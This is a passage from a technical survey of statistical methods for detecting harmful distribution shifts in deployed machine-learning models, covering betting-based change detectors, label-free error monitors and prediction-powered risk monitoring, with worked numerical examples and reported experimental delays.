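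This method needs a label after every prediction and a bounded loss, but it does not need independent inputs or any assumption about the kind of shift. The false-alarm guarantee applies only if the expected error rate, given the past, never exceeds the limit, so a brief, harmless excess can trigger an alarm that does not count as false. Timans and colleagues also monitor many decision thresholds at once, and the guarantee holds for each threshold separately, not for all of them together. In their experiments with satellite images, an alarm based on the raw average error rate often went off too early, while the betting method kept false alarms under control but with some delay. As with other betting processes, the delay is longer when the shift comes late, and it is shorter when the increase in errors is large. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly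 finds that the expected delay of its own detector depends inversely on the increase in loss.

### Error monitors with few or no labels

Labels are often too expensive to collect for every input. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* describes a monitor that needs them only before deployment. A second model learns to predict the monitored model's errors. The method then uses labelled data to set a cut-off on the predicted error, so that most inputs above it have large errors. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above this cut-off and raises an alarm if that share rises too far.

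The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that the share of inputs flagged by mistake never rises above its original level. Suppose the second model originally flags 10% of the inputs, 8% correctly and 2% by mistake. If it later flags 20%, the assumption implies that at least 18% of the inputs have large errors. But if the extra photographs are dark ones that the classifier labels correctly, the true figure is still 8%, and the alarm is false. The paper reports that its datasets violated the assumption only slightly, but an operator without new labels can't check whether it holds. The monitor also can't detect pure concept shift.

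The error predictor doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it can separate large errors from small ones. On US census data, where models trained in one state in 2014 made predictions for other states and years, the monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct an error rate estimated from many artificial ones. Another model labels the new inputs, and the monitor estimates the error rate from these labels. On a small sample that also has true labels, it measures how far the true error rate differs from the artificial-label estimate, and adds that difference. For instance, suppose the estimate from artificial labels is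 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 15% on the small sample, where the true rate is 20%. The corrected estimate is then $12 + (20 - 15) = 17\%$. It is correct on average however poor the artificial labels are, provided that the small sample comes from the same distribution as the rest. Better artificial labels make it less variable.

The improvement over using only the true labels was modest. Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step, and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. When they gradually added noise to images, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the alarm came at about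 step 500 instead of 530, and using a stronger labelling model moved it to about step 450.

An operator who can't label photographs regularly can use a coverage test to decide when to label some. If the classifier normally makes errors on 15% of the photographs, labeling about 130 chosen at random is enough to detect a rise to 25% with 90% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The operator should choose them from photographs that arrive after the alarm. A batch that raises a false alarm contains unusually many low-confidence photographs by chance, so its error rate will often be above average.
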